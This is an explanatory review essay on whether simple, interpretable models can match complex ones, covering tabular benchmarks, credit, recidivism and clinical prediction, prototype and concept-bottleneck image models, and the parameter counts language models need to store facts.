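The result depends partly on which datasets researchers include. In *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared boosted trees with neural networks. They left out datasets that were "too easy", where a single tree or a linear model scored close to complex models. This makes sense for comparing complex models, but it makes the remaining datasets unsuitable for estimating how often simple models suffice, because the clearest successes are missing.

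TabArena had a milder rule against trivial datasets, but it removed none, and the minimum dataset size matters more. Erickson and colleagues found well over a hundred tiny datasets in the earlier collections, many apparently from textbooks and tutorials. Complex models have the most trouble with estimation error on such small datasets, so excluding these datasets probably lowers the share of ties. Erickson and colleagues also removed data generated by known formulas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* excluded synthetic data because it could unfairly favor methods that search for formulas.

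Another TabArena rule excludes data that need a split by time or by group, such as data for predicting next year's customers from this year's. It excluded 68 datasets that passed the other tests, more than the 51 that remained. A model's score on a random split may be a poor guide to its accuracy on later data, and Lin and colleagues showed that leaving out an unstable pattern can then help. The ties and losses in TabArena apply only when new cases resemble the old ones. TabArena has since added a second collection, BeyondArena, and a paper on how well foundation models work when new cases differ from the old ones.

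The more recent *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, updated October 2026) tested 13 models on 19 datasets with between 435 and 48,800 rows. Logistic regression had an Elo rating of 554 and XGBoost 527, so logistic regression would be expected to win slightly more than half of their head-to-head comparisons. In TabArena's 2025 ratings, by contrast, tuned XGBoost led linear models by more than 500 points. The two benchmarks used different datasets and competing models, and probably different tuning. Foundation models were far ahead in the newer benchmark too, with LimiX-2 at 1503, so logistic regression's lead over XGBoost doesn't mean that it matches the best available model.

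### Adding better features

Erickson and colleagues used the columns mostly as they found them, and they warn that engineered features could change the ranking. The gap between logistic regression and the EBM suggests how much such features can help. An additive model like the EBM is equivalent to a linear model with extra columns, such as "aged 30 to 35" or "aged 35 to 40", and one weight for each, which makes it much larger than logistic regression. In a dataset on departing bank customers, the EBM closes 9.1 of the 10.1 points between logistic regression and the best model. In a second dataset on departing customers, it closes 10.8 of 11.6.

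Someone who knows the subject might achieve the same with fewer columns. For example, a new column in the coupon data could record how often the driver visits bars if the coupon is for a bar, and zero otherwise. A linear model could then use bar visits only where they are likely to matter. It is unknown whether a few such columns would close the 11.7-point gap.

Language models can now propose features of this kind. In 2023 Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and Frank Hutter introduced CAAFE, a program that gives a language model a description of the dataset and asks it to write code for new columns. CAAFE keeps a column only if adding it improves performance in validation. Across 14 datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.822, with gains on 11. The researchers noted that replacing logistic regression with a random forest gave them about the same improvement.

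However, the model that gained those 2.4 points was an early version of TabPFN, so the new columns helped a complex model too. New features narrow the gap only if they help the simple model more than the complex one. For example, if they add five points to logistic regression and two to a foundation model, a six-point gap shrinks to three.

Sungwon Han, Jinsung Yoon and colleagues tested a simple model on features written by a language model in *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (2024). Their program, FeatLLM, gives a language model a few labelled rows and prompts it to write rules that indicate each outcome. It turns the rules into yes-or-no columns and combines them in a linear model. With very few training rows, FeatLLM performed about 10% better on average than other methods designed for such cases, including one that uses a language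 model to predict each row directly. The paper did not compare FeatLLM with the foundation models of 2026, so it remains unclear whether a small linear model using features written by language models can match those models.

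## What do credit, criminal justice and medicine show?

The claim that simple models are accurate enough matters most for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who stays in jail and which patient needs urgent care. Boner and colleagues cite studies of lending, criminal justice and healthcare, and write that interpretable models tend to be as accurate as black boxes in these areas. But a complex model is clearly more accurate on some hospital records.

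### The FICO credit data

In 2018 FICO (formerly Fair Isaac), where Hoadley had built his scorecard, held a public competition on explaining complex models. It released about 10,000 applications for credit lines secured on a home. Each application has 23 features from credit-bureau records, and the label is whether the customer fell at least 90 days behind within two years. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought no model of these data could be both accurate and interpretable.

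*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition entry, an additive model that divides each feature into intervals and gives points for each interval. The model groups the features into ten themes, such as late payments, converts each theme's points into a separate risk estimate, and combines the ten estimates in a weighted sum. For some features, the estimated risk can only rise or only fall as the value increases, so a longer credit history can never count against an applicant.

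The table gives average accuracy over ten rounds of cross-validation. In the middle column, every method used the additive model's intervals as yes-or-no features. In the last column, the methods used the original features.

| Model | Accuracy with intervals (%) | Accuracy with original features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 73.8 | – |
| XGBoost | 73.2 | 70.9 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1 | 69.9 |
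| Boosted trees (another program) | 72.3 | 69.4 |
| 8-layer neural network | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| Single CART tree | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Random forest | 69.7 | 67.9 |

With the intervals, each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about two percentage points across the ten test folds. The ranges for most of the models therefore overlap, but the models may still differ in accuracy. An average over ten folds varies much less than the result on one fold, and all the models were tested on the same folds, so their scores can be compared fold by fold. Chen and colleagues made this comparison and found that the additive model was significantly better than the random forest, the boosted trees and some of the neural networks.

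The additive model had the highest average, so it is good enough at any tolerance, at least against the complex models in this comparison. A newer complex model might do better, as a foundation model did on the small credit samples of Baesens and colleagues.

The intervals helped logistic regression more than they helped XGBoost, and reduced the gap between them from 1.0 to 0.1 points. Better features can therefore make a simple model perform about as well as a complex one. XGBoost's gain is odd, since it can choose its own cut-offs, but having fewer to choose from may have reduced overfitting. Chen and colleagues picked the cut-offs by how well they separated defaulters from other customers. If they used the whole table for this, the test rows influenced the features, and the scores in the middle column are slightly too high.

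The additive model uses all 23 features, so it is hardly small enough for a card. Several smaller models come close to it:

- A decision tree with seven leaves, which GOSDT found in about eight seconds, is right about 72% of the time, according to Rudin and colleagues.
- An additive model with 11 features is right 72.4% of the time.
- A set of two rules with three conditions each is right 72% of the time, as *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports.

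When the intervals are taken into account, all three are as good as XGBoost at a tolerance of two points, but only the 11-feature model is at a tolerance of one point. The rules also do worse by other measures. Chen and colleagues tested the method that produced them and found an accuracy of 71.1% but an AUC of only 0.621, compared with 0.806 for their own model. Part of this difference is probably because a yes-or-no rule can't rank the applicants within each group. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would need that ranking.

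One of the 23 features, the "external risk estimate", already combines several signs of risk into one number, so a small tree that uses it relies on someone else's calculations. The additive model seems to depend on it very little. Rudin and colleagues report that scrambling this column raises the loss of boosted trees by 18% but that of the additive model by only 1%.

The applicants' outcomes were also unusually hard to predict. The lender had already screened them as at risk, and about half fell behind on payments. Rudin and colleagues find this encouraging, because simple models that succeed here might succeed on many other high-stakes problems. However, noisy outcomes tend to narrow the gaps between models, so a simple model may match a complex one more easily on this group than on most others. The FICO data do not show how large the gap would be among ordinary applicants, most of whom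 repay.

### Predicting reoffending

Courts in several US states use COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending with a secret formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later arrests of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Researchers have used these records ever since to test whether a public formula could do as well.

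In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid report that a logistic regression using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. Always predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time. Neither adding five more features nor replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine that could draw curved boundaries improved accuracy.

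COMPAS may not be a complex model, so this result is weaker evidence than often assumed that a tiny model can match a complex one. Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as using up to 137 features, but its maker replied that the risk score uses only six inputs and that the others serve different purposes. If so, the comparison shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy, but provides little evidence about complexity. The support vector machine is a better test, though it used only seven features.

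Elaine Angelino, Nicholas Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, found an even more readable model of the same records in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* (2017). It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, and the exact search used to find it also produces a proof that it is optimal.

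Boner and colleagues extended the comparison to other recidivism data. In a presentation of their 2024 paper, they list the number of leaves in trees that reach "black-box accuracy". The table combines these counts with details from the paper. NIJ is the US National Institute of Justice, which released records of people on parole in Georgia.

| Dataset | Rows | Leaves | Penalty per leaf (percentage points) |
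|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 20,000 | 7 | 0.11 |
| Broward | 1,954 | 9 | 0.38 |
| NIJ | 16,264 | 10 | 0.11 |

On four credit datasets, including FICO, trees with four or five leaves were enough. But the slides don't give the accuracy of the black boxes, so a reader can't tell what tolerance Boner and colleagues had in mind. In the paper's plots, none of the four recidivism trees is much more than 73% accurate.

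The leaf counts also depend on the method. Boner and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the penalty for each dataset, and the reduction in error required for each leaf was seven times as large for the COMPAS tree as for the NIJ tree. The five-leaf tree is therefore the best one at its penalty, and a smaller tree might be nearly as accurate. The program that prepared the data took its cut-offs from a boosted-tree model, so finding the simple model relied partly on a complex one.

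For some of the credit data, Boner and colleagues discarded rows until both outcomes were equally common. Otherwise, the best small tree might have had a single leaf that approved everyone. Balancing the data makes the trees more informative, but their accuracy on a balanced sample isn't the accuracy a lender would see among its own customers.

### Predicting how lives turn out

Reoffending is one of many outcomes that researchers have tried to predict years ahead. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues invited other researchers to predict six outcomes for American families when a child reached 15, including the child's grades, eviction and material hardship. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020)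 reports the results of 160 teams.

Each entry's score was its R², the share by which it reduced squared error compared with predicting the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average.

A regression with four predictors did almost as well as the best entries. Three of the predictors described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was usually an earlier measurement of the outcome. For grades, it was a measure of the child's school performance at age nine.

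A very small model tied with the best model from 160 teams. But the teams had only about 2,100 families to train on, or one for every six variables. Estimation error could easily have hidden a complex pattern that a larger sample would reveal.

National population registers supply much larger samples. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Germans Savcisens, Tina Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used Danish records covering about six million people. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer that processes a person's jobs, income and medical diagnoses as a sequence of dated events, much as a language model processes words. It was better than logistic regression, life tables and simpler neural networks at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It was right about 78% of the time on a test group in which about half had died.

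The register study suggests that a complex model can outperform a simple one when the data include far more people and more detailed histories. But death within four years may be easier to predict than grades or eviction, because years of diagnoses are directly relevant to a person's risk of dying. The study therefore does not show that complex models would have outperformed simple ones in the Fragile Families Challenge if they had been given the same kind of data.

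In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Rachel Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why predictions had failed. They distinguish error that better learning could remove from error that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. The second kind arises when something important happens after the last survey interview, or when the survey didn't cover it. Registers can record more events, but they also leave out much of what happens within a family.

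### Reviews of clinical prediction

In medicine, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning on clinical data. The review left out images, signals and data with very many variables. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors.

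They also judged whether each of the 282 comparisons was fair. A comparison had a high risk of bias if, for example, a model might have been tuned on the test data or the two methods used different predictors. They averaged differences in AUC on a logit scale, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), on which a given difference in AUC counts for more when the AUCs are near 1. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 on this scale, equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.75 to 0.81.

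Much of machine learning's apparent advantage therefore came from studies with possible flaws. But the fair comparisons don't rule out a real difference. Their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so where logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the average for machine learning could be between about 0.71 and 0.78.

Christodoulou and colleagues also averaged over all kinds of machine learning, including single decision trees, which did worse than the rest. Their review therefore does not compare logistic regression with the best complex model. The typical study they reviewed had only eight patients with the rarer outcome for each predictor, which puts complex models at a disadvantage.

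More recent reviews reach different conclusions, and most of them criticise the studies they cover. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) found average AUCs of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for the best machine-learning model in each study. The difference was not significant, but 75% of the studies had a high risk of bias. None of the studies checked calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates (for instance, whether about 20 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% become ill).

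*Prediction of frailty in community older adults based on machine learning*, published in 2026, reports an even closer match, with 0.785 for regression and 0.784 for machine learning. But the regression figure comes from only four models and has a confidence interval of 0.615 to 0.955. The reviewers warn that this can't show there is no difference.

Machine learning detected blocked coronary arteries much better than traditional approaches did in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 12 studies with 89,143 patients. Its average AUC was 0.09 higher. However, the traditional approaches were mostly published scores such as the Framingham Risk Score, which doctors use to estimate long-term risk, not to detect an existing blockage. Two of the 12 "machine-learning" models were logistic regressions, and where a study had several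 models, the review used the one with the highest AUC. The 0.09 difference therefore partly measures the advantage of fitting a new model, simple or complex, to the patients being studied.

Across all 41 studies in the review, the average AUC was 0.78 for logistic regression, 0.79 for deep learning and 0.82 for XGBoost. Guo and colleagues rated 38% of the models at high risk of bias. The studies of each method also used different patients and predictors, which can matter more than the choice of method. In *Machine learning based prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk*, a 2024 review, random forests averaged 0.865 and XGBoost 0.776. These two methods usually score much closer together on the same data.

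Two other reviews lean towards machine learning but have similar problems:

- *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* covers 196 studies and reports better predictions from machine learning for every type of cancer except cervical cancer. Many of the studies did not compare it consistently with conventional models.
- *Machine Learning Algorithms Versus Classical Regression Models in Pre-Eclampsia Prediction* gives AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for machine learning and 0.66 to 0.89 for regression among studies with a low risk of bias. But 60% of the regression studies and more than 40% of the machine-learning studies had a high risk.

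The reviews support the view that logistic regression often comes close to the best complex model on tabular clinical data, but few of them show whether it comes within one or two points.

### Spotting patients who are getting worse

Hospitals provide a clearer case in which a complex model outperforms a simple one. Many of them use the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which the Royal College of Physicians introduced in Britain in 2012. A nurse can calculate it without a computer by giving up to three points for each of several measurements, such as breathing rate, pulse and temperature, and adding them up. A patient with a breathing rate of 22, a pulse of 115 and a temperature of 38.5°C gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, enough to call for an urgent review.

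*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with five other scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the north-eastern United States. Each score predicted whether a patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on nearly 1.8 million admissions to 21 hospitals. The table gives the AUC in each study.

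| Score | Type | Edelson and colleagues | Churpek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | boosted trees | 0.895 | 0.834 |
| eCARTv2 | logistic regression | – | 0.775 |
| NEWS | points added by hand | 0.829 | 0.766 |
| Rothman Index | proprietary | 0.828 | – |
| Epic Deterioration Index | proprietary | 0.808 | – |

The boosted trees beat NEWS by more than six points in both studies, and the difference would matter on a ward. At cut-offs where the two scores were about equally sensitive, eCARTv5 would have raised an alert for 41,540 (36%) fewer patients than NEWS, but it would have missed 66 more of the 16,693 patients who got worse. Some of the researchers work for AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, so an independent comparison would be useful.

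More complex scores were not always more accurate. Edelson and colleagues were surprised that NEWS did at least as well as two proprietary AI scores, one of them the most widely available score of its kind. A hospital that replaced NEWS with the Epic index would have had a score that was less accurate and harder to interpret.

The gap between eCARTv5 and the simple scores also has more than one cause. The boosted trees use 97 inputs, including laboratory results and trends, while NEWS uses only a few current measurements. A scoring system could use two of the most important inputs, the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure in the past 24 hours. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* treated such differences in predictors as a high risk of bias, and marked down three of 12 studies for them.

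The older logistic version of eCART did slightly better than the boosted trees in one of the three health systems that Churpek and colleagues studied, with an AUC of 0.812 against 0.807. But on later admissions to the same hospitals, the boosted trees did better, with an AUC of 0.817 against 0.774.

*Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission* helps to show how much of the gap comes from using an old score. On patients from outside the original data, the old score, NEWS, had an AUC of 0.67, a newly fitted logistic regression 0.77 and XGBoost 0.82. Logistic regression therefore made up 0.10 of the 0.15 difference between NEWS and XGBoost. The remaining 0.05 is still a substantial loss for a hospital that tolerates only 0.01 or 0.02.

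### What separates the losses from the ties

The ties and losses come from different kinds of records. The FICO and COMPAS data have one row per person, a few columns that already summarise years of history, and an outcome up to two years away. Hospital monitoring produces a stream of new measurements, and the outcome is only hours away, which leaves less time for chance events to affect it. Recent changes in several measurements can also give doctors more information than any one reading. The boosted trees were also trained on 901,491 admissions, about 90 times as many cases as in the FICO data.

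Like hospital monitoring data, card transactions arrive continuously, and each one can be judged only against the card's recent history. In *Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud* (2011), Siddhartha Bhattacharyya, Sanjeev Jha and colleagues compared logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests on real transactions. The random forests caught more fraud, with fewer false alarms, among the transactions they ranked as most suspicious, which are the ones investigators have time to check.

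These differences tend to occur together, so the studies can't show which of them matters most. Even on rich medical records, a complex model doesn't always predict better than a simple one. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023), Chloe Zhu, Muhang Tian and colleagues, again including Rudin, built new scoring systems from intensive-care data. These predicted deaths in hospital better than two established scores, and about as well as far larger black-box models. Their program searched for the best number of points to give each measurement, whereas the older scores relied much more on experts' choices.

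Nobody seems to have run the corresponding test for patients on ordinary wards, which would use such a program to find the best score based on any ten of eCART's 97 inputs. The hospital studies show that NEWS is less accurate than boosted trees, but they don't show whether a better score, still short enough for a nurse to add up, could catch most of the patients that boosted trees catch.

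## Does the claim extend to images, sound and text?

Most of the evidence for accurate simple models comes from tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as a patient's pulse or a borrower's missed payments. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of brightness values and a recording as a series of air-pressure readings, and small models usually do badly on such raw numbers. Researchers who want readable models of images, sound or text have therefore changed the claim, and look for models of any size that have a readable structure.

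### Why small models fail on raw signals

A single pixel carries almost no information about what a photograph shows. If someone photographing a bird moves the camera slightly, the picture still shows the bird, but nearly every pixel changes. A decision tree with ten leaves tests at most nine pixels, so it has very little information with which to identify the bird.

A weighted sum of all the pixels does better, but not by much. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as ships and frogs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so even a linear model isn't small, with 3,072 weights for each of the ten classes. It typically gets about 40% of new photographs right. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 98.5% for a model built on a large network.

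Sound poses the same problem. Suppose a model has to tell two equally loud pure tones apart, from recordings that start at random points in the cycle. Any single reading has the same range of likely values for both tones, so a tree with one split can only guess. A weighted sum of all the readings is right at most 75% of the time. Starting a recording half a cycle later changes the sign of every reading and therefore of the sum, so for each tone the sum is positive as often as it is negative. Wherever the cut-off is, at least one tone falls on the wrong side of it at least half the time. But if the table has a column for the loudness at each pitch, a tree with one split makes no mistakes.

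Many image tasks also have very little label noise. If a model gets 98.5% of CIFAR-10 right, at most about 1.5% of the labels are impossible to predict from the pictures. By comparison, the best models of the FICO credit data are wrong about a quarter of the time. Label noise narrows the gap between a good model and a poor one, but so little noise hardly narrows it.

Some image tasks are noisier. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin describes work with radiologists that found a new sign in mammograms, a type of asymmetry between the breasts, that can predict cancer years in advance. Whether a healthy woman will develop cancer is much less certain than whether a photograph shows a frog, so a simple model based on a few such signs might come close to the best network. But that model would still need the asymmetry to be measured from the pixels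 first.

### From small to structured

Rudin wrote in 2018 that sparsity makes no sense for pixels, and suggested starting from how people explain visual judgements to each other. A bird expert, for example, points to parts of the picture, such as the head or the tail, and explains why each one matters. Rudin proposed building networks that have to reach their answers the same way.

In the earlier formula, the simple class F1 now contains networks of any size whose final steps have a prescribed form, and F2 contains networks without that restriction. The claim is still that some member of F1 comes within the tolerance of the best member of F2. But the counting argument against small models no longer applies, because a member of F1 can have hundreds of millions of weights.

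The new claim can also become trivial. If F1 requires only that the answer come from a set of named scores, a network could have one score per species, such as "looks like a blue jay", and predict the species with the highest score. Every ordinary classifier already has this form, so F1 would contain everything in F2. To avoid this, the scores must describe something other than the answer, and people must be able to check them.

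### Prototype networks

In *This Looks Like That*, first released in 2018, Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of earlier pictures. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, with a list of numbers describing each cell.
2. The network also stores a set of prototypes, which are lists of the same kind. Training ties each prototype to a patch of a training photograph, such as the head of one particular blue jay, so that people can look at it.
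3. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell in the grid and converts its distance d into a similarity, ln((d² + 1)/(d² + 0.0001)). A perfect match scores 9.2, and a distance of 1 scores 0.7.
4. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the network predicts the species with the highest score.

In Rudin's example, the network classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because parts such as its face, chest and tail feathers resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training photographs. A reader can judge each comparison by eye and redo the final sum.

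Researchers usually test these networks on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) trained several of the networks and counted their prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists accuracies for some of the same designs.

| Network | Accuracy in *Comprehensive Evaluation* (%) | Prototypes in total | Prototypes used per picture | Accuracy in *Personalized Interpretability* (%) |
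|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 | 85.5 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 | – |
| ProtoTree | – | – | – | 82.2 |

The two figures for ProtoPool differ by 18 points. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* deliberately tested the designs under less than ideal training conditions, and the underlying image networks may also have differed. Even the readable part of these models can be large. An average ProtoPNet prediction uses more than a thousand prototypes, which is more than anyone would check one by one.

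Rudin reported in 2018 that prototype networks had so far been as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. Unconstrained networks have improved since then. In 2023 Po-Yung Chou, Yu-Yung Kao and Cheng-Hung Lin reported an accuracy of over 93% on CUB for a network without prototypes, more than seven points above the best figure in the table. A prototype network that matched the best network in 2018 may therefore be much less accurate than the best one now.

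A prototype can also be less meaningful than it looks. *Personalized Interpretability* shows one that responds to both the head and the wing of a bird, and describes a way to split it in two. Accuracy does not reveal such faults. When *OPAL* (2026) removed two components from its prototype network, accuracy on CUB fell only slightly, but the prototypes matched the same part of the bird much less consistently across pictures, and random noise in the picture changed the matches more often.

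The same design works for sound once a program has converted the recording into a picture of loudness by pitch and time. In *AudioProtoPNet* (2024), René Heinrich, Lukas Rauch and colleagues used it to identify birds from their calls. The prototypes are short stretches of song that people can listen to. The model's average AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for Perch, a leading black-box model of bird sounds. A structured model can therefore match a strong unstructured one on sound. The two models also differed in their training data and underlying networks, so the difference in AUC does not measure the effect of the prototypes.

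### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model bases its answer on named concepts instead of earlier pictures. A network first turns a photograph of a bird into a score for each concept on a list, such as "curved beak" or "red wing". A second model, often a weighted sum, then predicts the species from those scores alone. In the original version, from 2020, training requires labels for every concept as well as the species, and it penalises mistakes about both. If the network gives a high score to "curved beak" for a bird with a straight one, a person can correct the score and see how the prediction changes.

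Labelling every concept by hand takes a lot of work, so many newer versions use CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which can measure how well a phrase matches a picture. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of each class from reference material, and trained the network to match each description to the relevant parts of the picture. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the matches. The model's accuracy was 98.5% on CIFAR-10, 89.2% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 89.1% on CUB.

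On all three, Zhong and colleagues' concept model was more accurate than a black-box model that applied a linear classifier directly to CLIP's internal numbers, so restricting the last step to concepts did not reduce accuracy. But Chou and colleagues' network is about four points more accurate than the concept model on CUB, so a tolerance of one or two points would exclude the concept model.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, tried to make the list of concepts short as well. They start with thousands of unnamed patterns that a program has found in the internal numbers of an image network. They also train a black-box classifier on the same network to serve as a teacher. In each round, they find the pictures where the concept model differs most from the teacher, and the regions of those pictures that influence the teacher but not the concept model. They then add the pattern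 that best accounts for the difference to the list. A program proposes names for the selected patterns only at the end, and people should then check them.

On most of the six image collections they tested, the resulting lists were enough to match the teacher's accuracy, and they contained about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods that also worked without concept labels. The final model can stop early on easy pictures, using only the first few concepts. The method also worked on two text collections, including one of news articles to be sorted by topic.

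With images, sound and text, as with tables, a weighted sum can be enough once it has the right columns. But here a network with a very large number of weights computes those columns.

### What the concept scores measure

Critics object that the part of the model that computes the concepts remains opaque. A defender can reply that people don't need to follow the calculation behind "curved beak" if they can see in the picture whether the beak is curved, just as a doctor can use a blood test without knowing its chemistry. That reply works only if the model's score for "curved beak" depends on the beak and not on something else in the picture.

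Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* by training classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each bird photograph, without the picture itself. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept models get more than 70% right, so they seem to use information that the concepts do not express.

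One source of that information is the way researchers usually prepare the labels. They take a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if it shows only the bird's head. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network can therefore match every concept label by first identifying the species and then assigning that species' usual concepts. Such a model still has the prescribed form, although it was meant to identify the species from the concepts.

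Saralajew and colleagues limited the network so that each concept score could depend only on a small patch of the picture. A classifier using the concept scores could then reach only 43% accuracy, down from 72% and close to what the human annotations support. Even with this limit, scores for the body, wings and tail often depended on the head. In a variant that passes extra unnamed numbers along with the concepts, covering the relevant part of the bird hardly changed the scores.

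A concept model that uses only what its concepts' names describe might exceed 37.5%. Each photograph had only one annotator, who sometimes made mistakes, and a yes-or-no label can't record how curved a beak is. A longer list of concepts might also help. But a concept model's 89% accuracy on CUB doesn't show that 89% is possible using only what the names describe.

Preventing this kind of leakage doesn't always lower accuracy. In many modern image networks, the numbers that describe one patch also contain information from the rest of the picture. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a model that keeps the parts separate and compares it with part-based models that don't, using eleven image collections. The separated model was the most accurate on five, including CUB, and level or nearly level with the best on two. It was less accurate on the other four, and the backgrounds may partly explain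 why. A patch of sea, for example, makes a ship more likely, but a model that receives only the ship can't use that information.

### Facts take up space

Words are easier for a simple model to use than pixels because each word has a meaning. A weighted list of words can sort news by topic or filter spam well. A language model is harder to keep simple because it predicts the next word of any text and so can answer questions about almost anything. To do this without looking things up, it has to store many facts, which can't fit into a small number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

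The reason is the same as for data that a model has to memorise. Nobody can work out the year in which a particular university opened from general principles. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, enough to pick one year out of roughly 500. If a model must store F unrelated facts of b bits each, and can hold c bits in each parameter, it needs at least

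F × b / c

parameters. An index card of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits a character, has room for fewer than 900 founding years.

Several groups have measured c. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, with each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer chosen at random. These details amount to about 47 bits per person. They used how accurately a model reproduced the details to calculate the least information it must contain. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and the standard design stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 times.

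In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured how much the trained model shortened a description of the strings. As they added strings, this saving grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only 0.78, so the figure depends on the task and the training.

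The table shows how many parameters a model would need to store a billion unrelated founding years. These take up 9 billion bits if the question supplies each organisation's name.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 4.5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 9.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 11.5 |

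These figures show how much particular models stored, and better-trained models might store more. A parameter can't store more bits than it occupies in memory, so at 16 bits per parameter, storing a billion founding years takes at least 0.56 billion parameters.

Compressing a finished model does not remove the limit. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each parameter to 8 bits lost no stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the knowledge stored per parameter from 2 bits to 0.7. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold about 5 billion bits of knowledge instead of 14 billion. They estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits.

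A database of a billion founding years would also be large, but anyone could read any line of it. So a readable model of factual knowledge may exist, even though a small one can't. Connecting a small language model to such a database moves the facts out of the model without reducing the total information.

### Small models that nobody had found yet

Skills such as reasoning and following instructions take up much less space in a model than facts do, and developers keep finding smaller models that have these skills. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this trend by capability density, which is roughly the size a reference model would need to match a model's test scores, divided by that model's actual size. Density doubles about every 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), which summarises the fit to 29 open models.

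Li's example is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on common reasoning tests. A doubling every 3.3 months would produce that tenfold reduction in 11 months, so either the example understates the progress or the rate does not hold for three years.

This is strong evidence that failing to find a simple model is only weak evidence that none exists. If the 2026 model has the same general design as those of 2023, its 7 billion numbers were already one possible setting of a 2023 network. An analyst who compared the best models of each size in 2023 would have wrongly concluded that matching the larger model took far more than 7 billion parameters, because developers didn't yet know how to train the smaller one.

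However, the smaller model is no more readable than the larger one. It also matches only the best model of 2023, and the large models of 2026 are much better. Developers can use many of the same training improvements to build both smaller equivalents of old models and better large ones.

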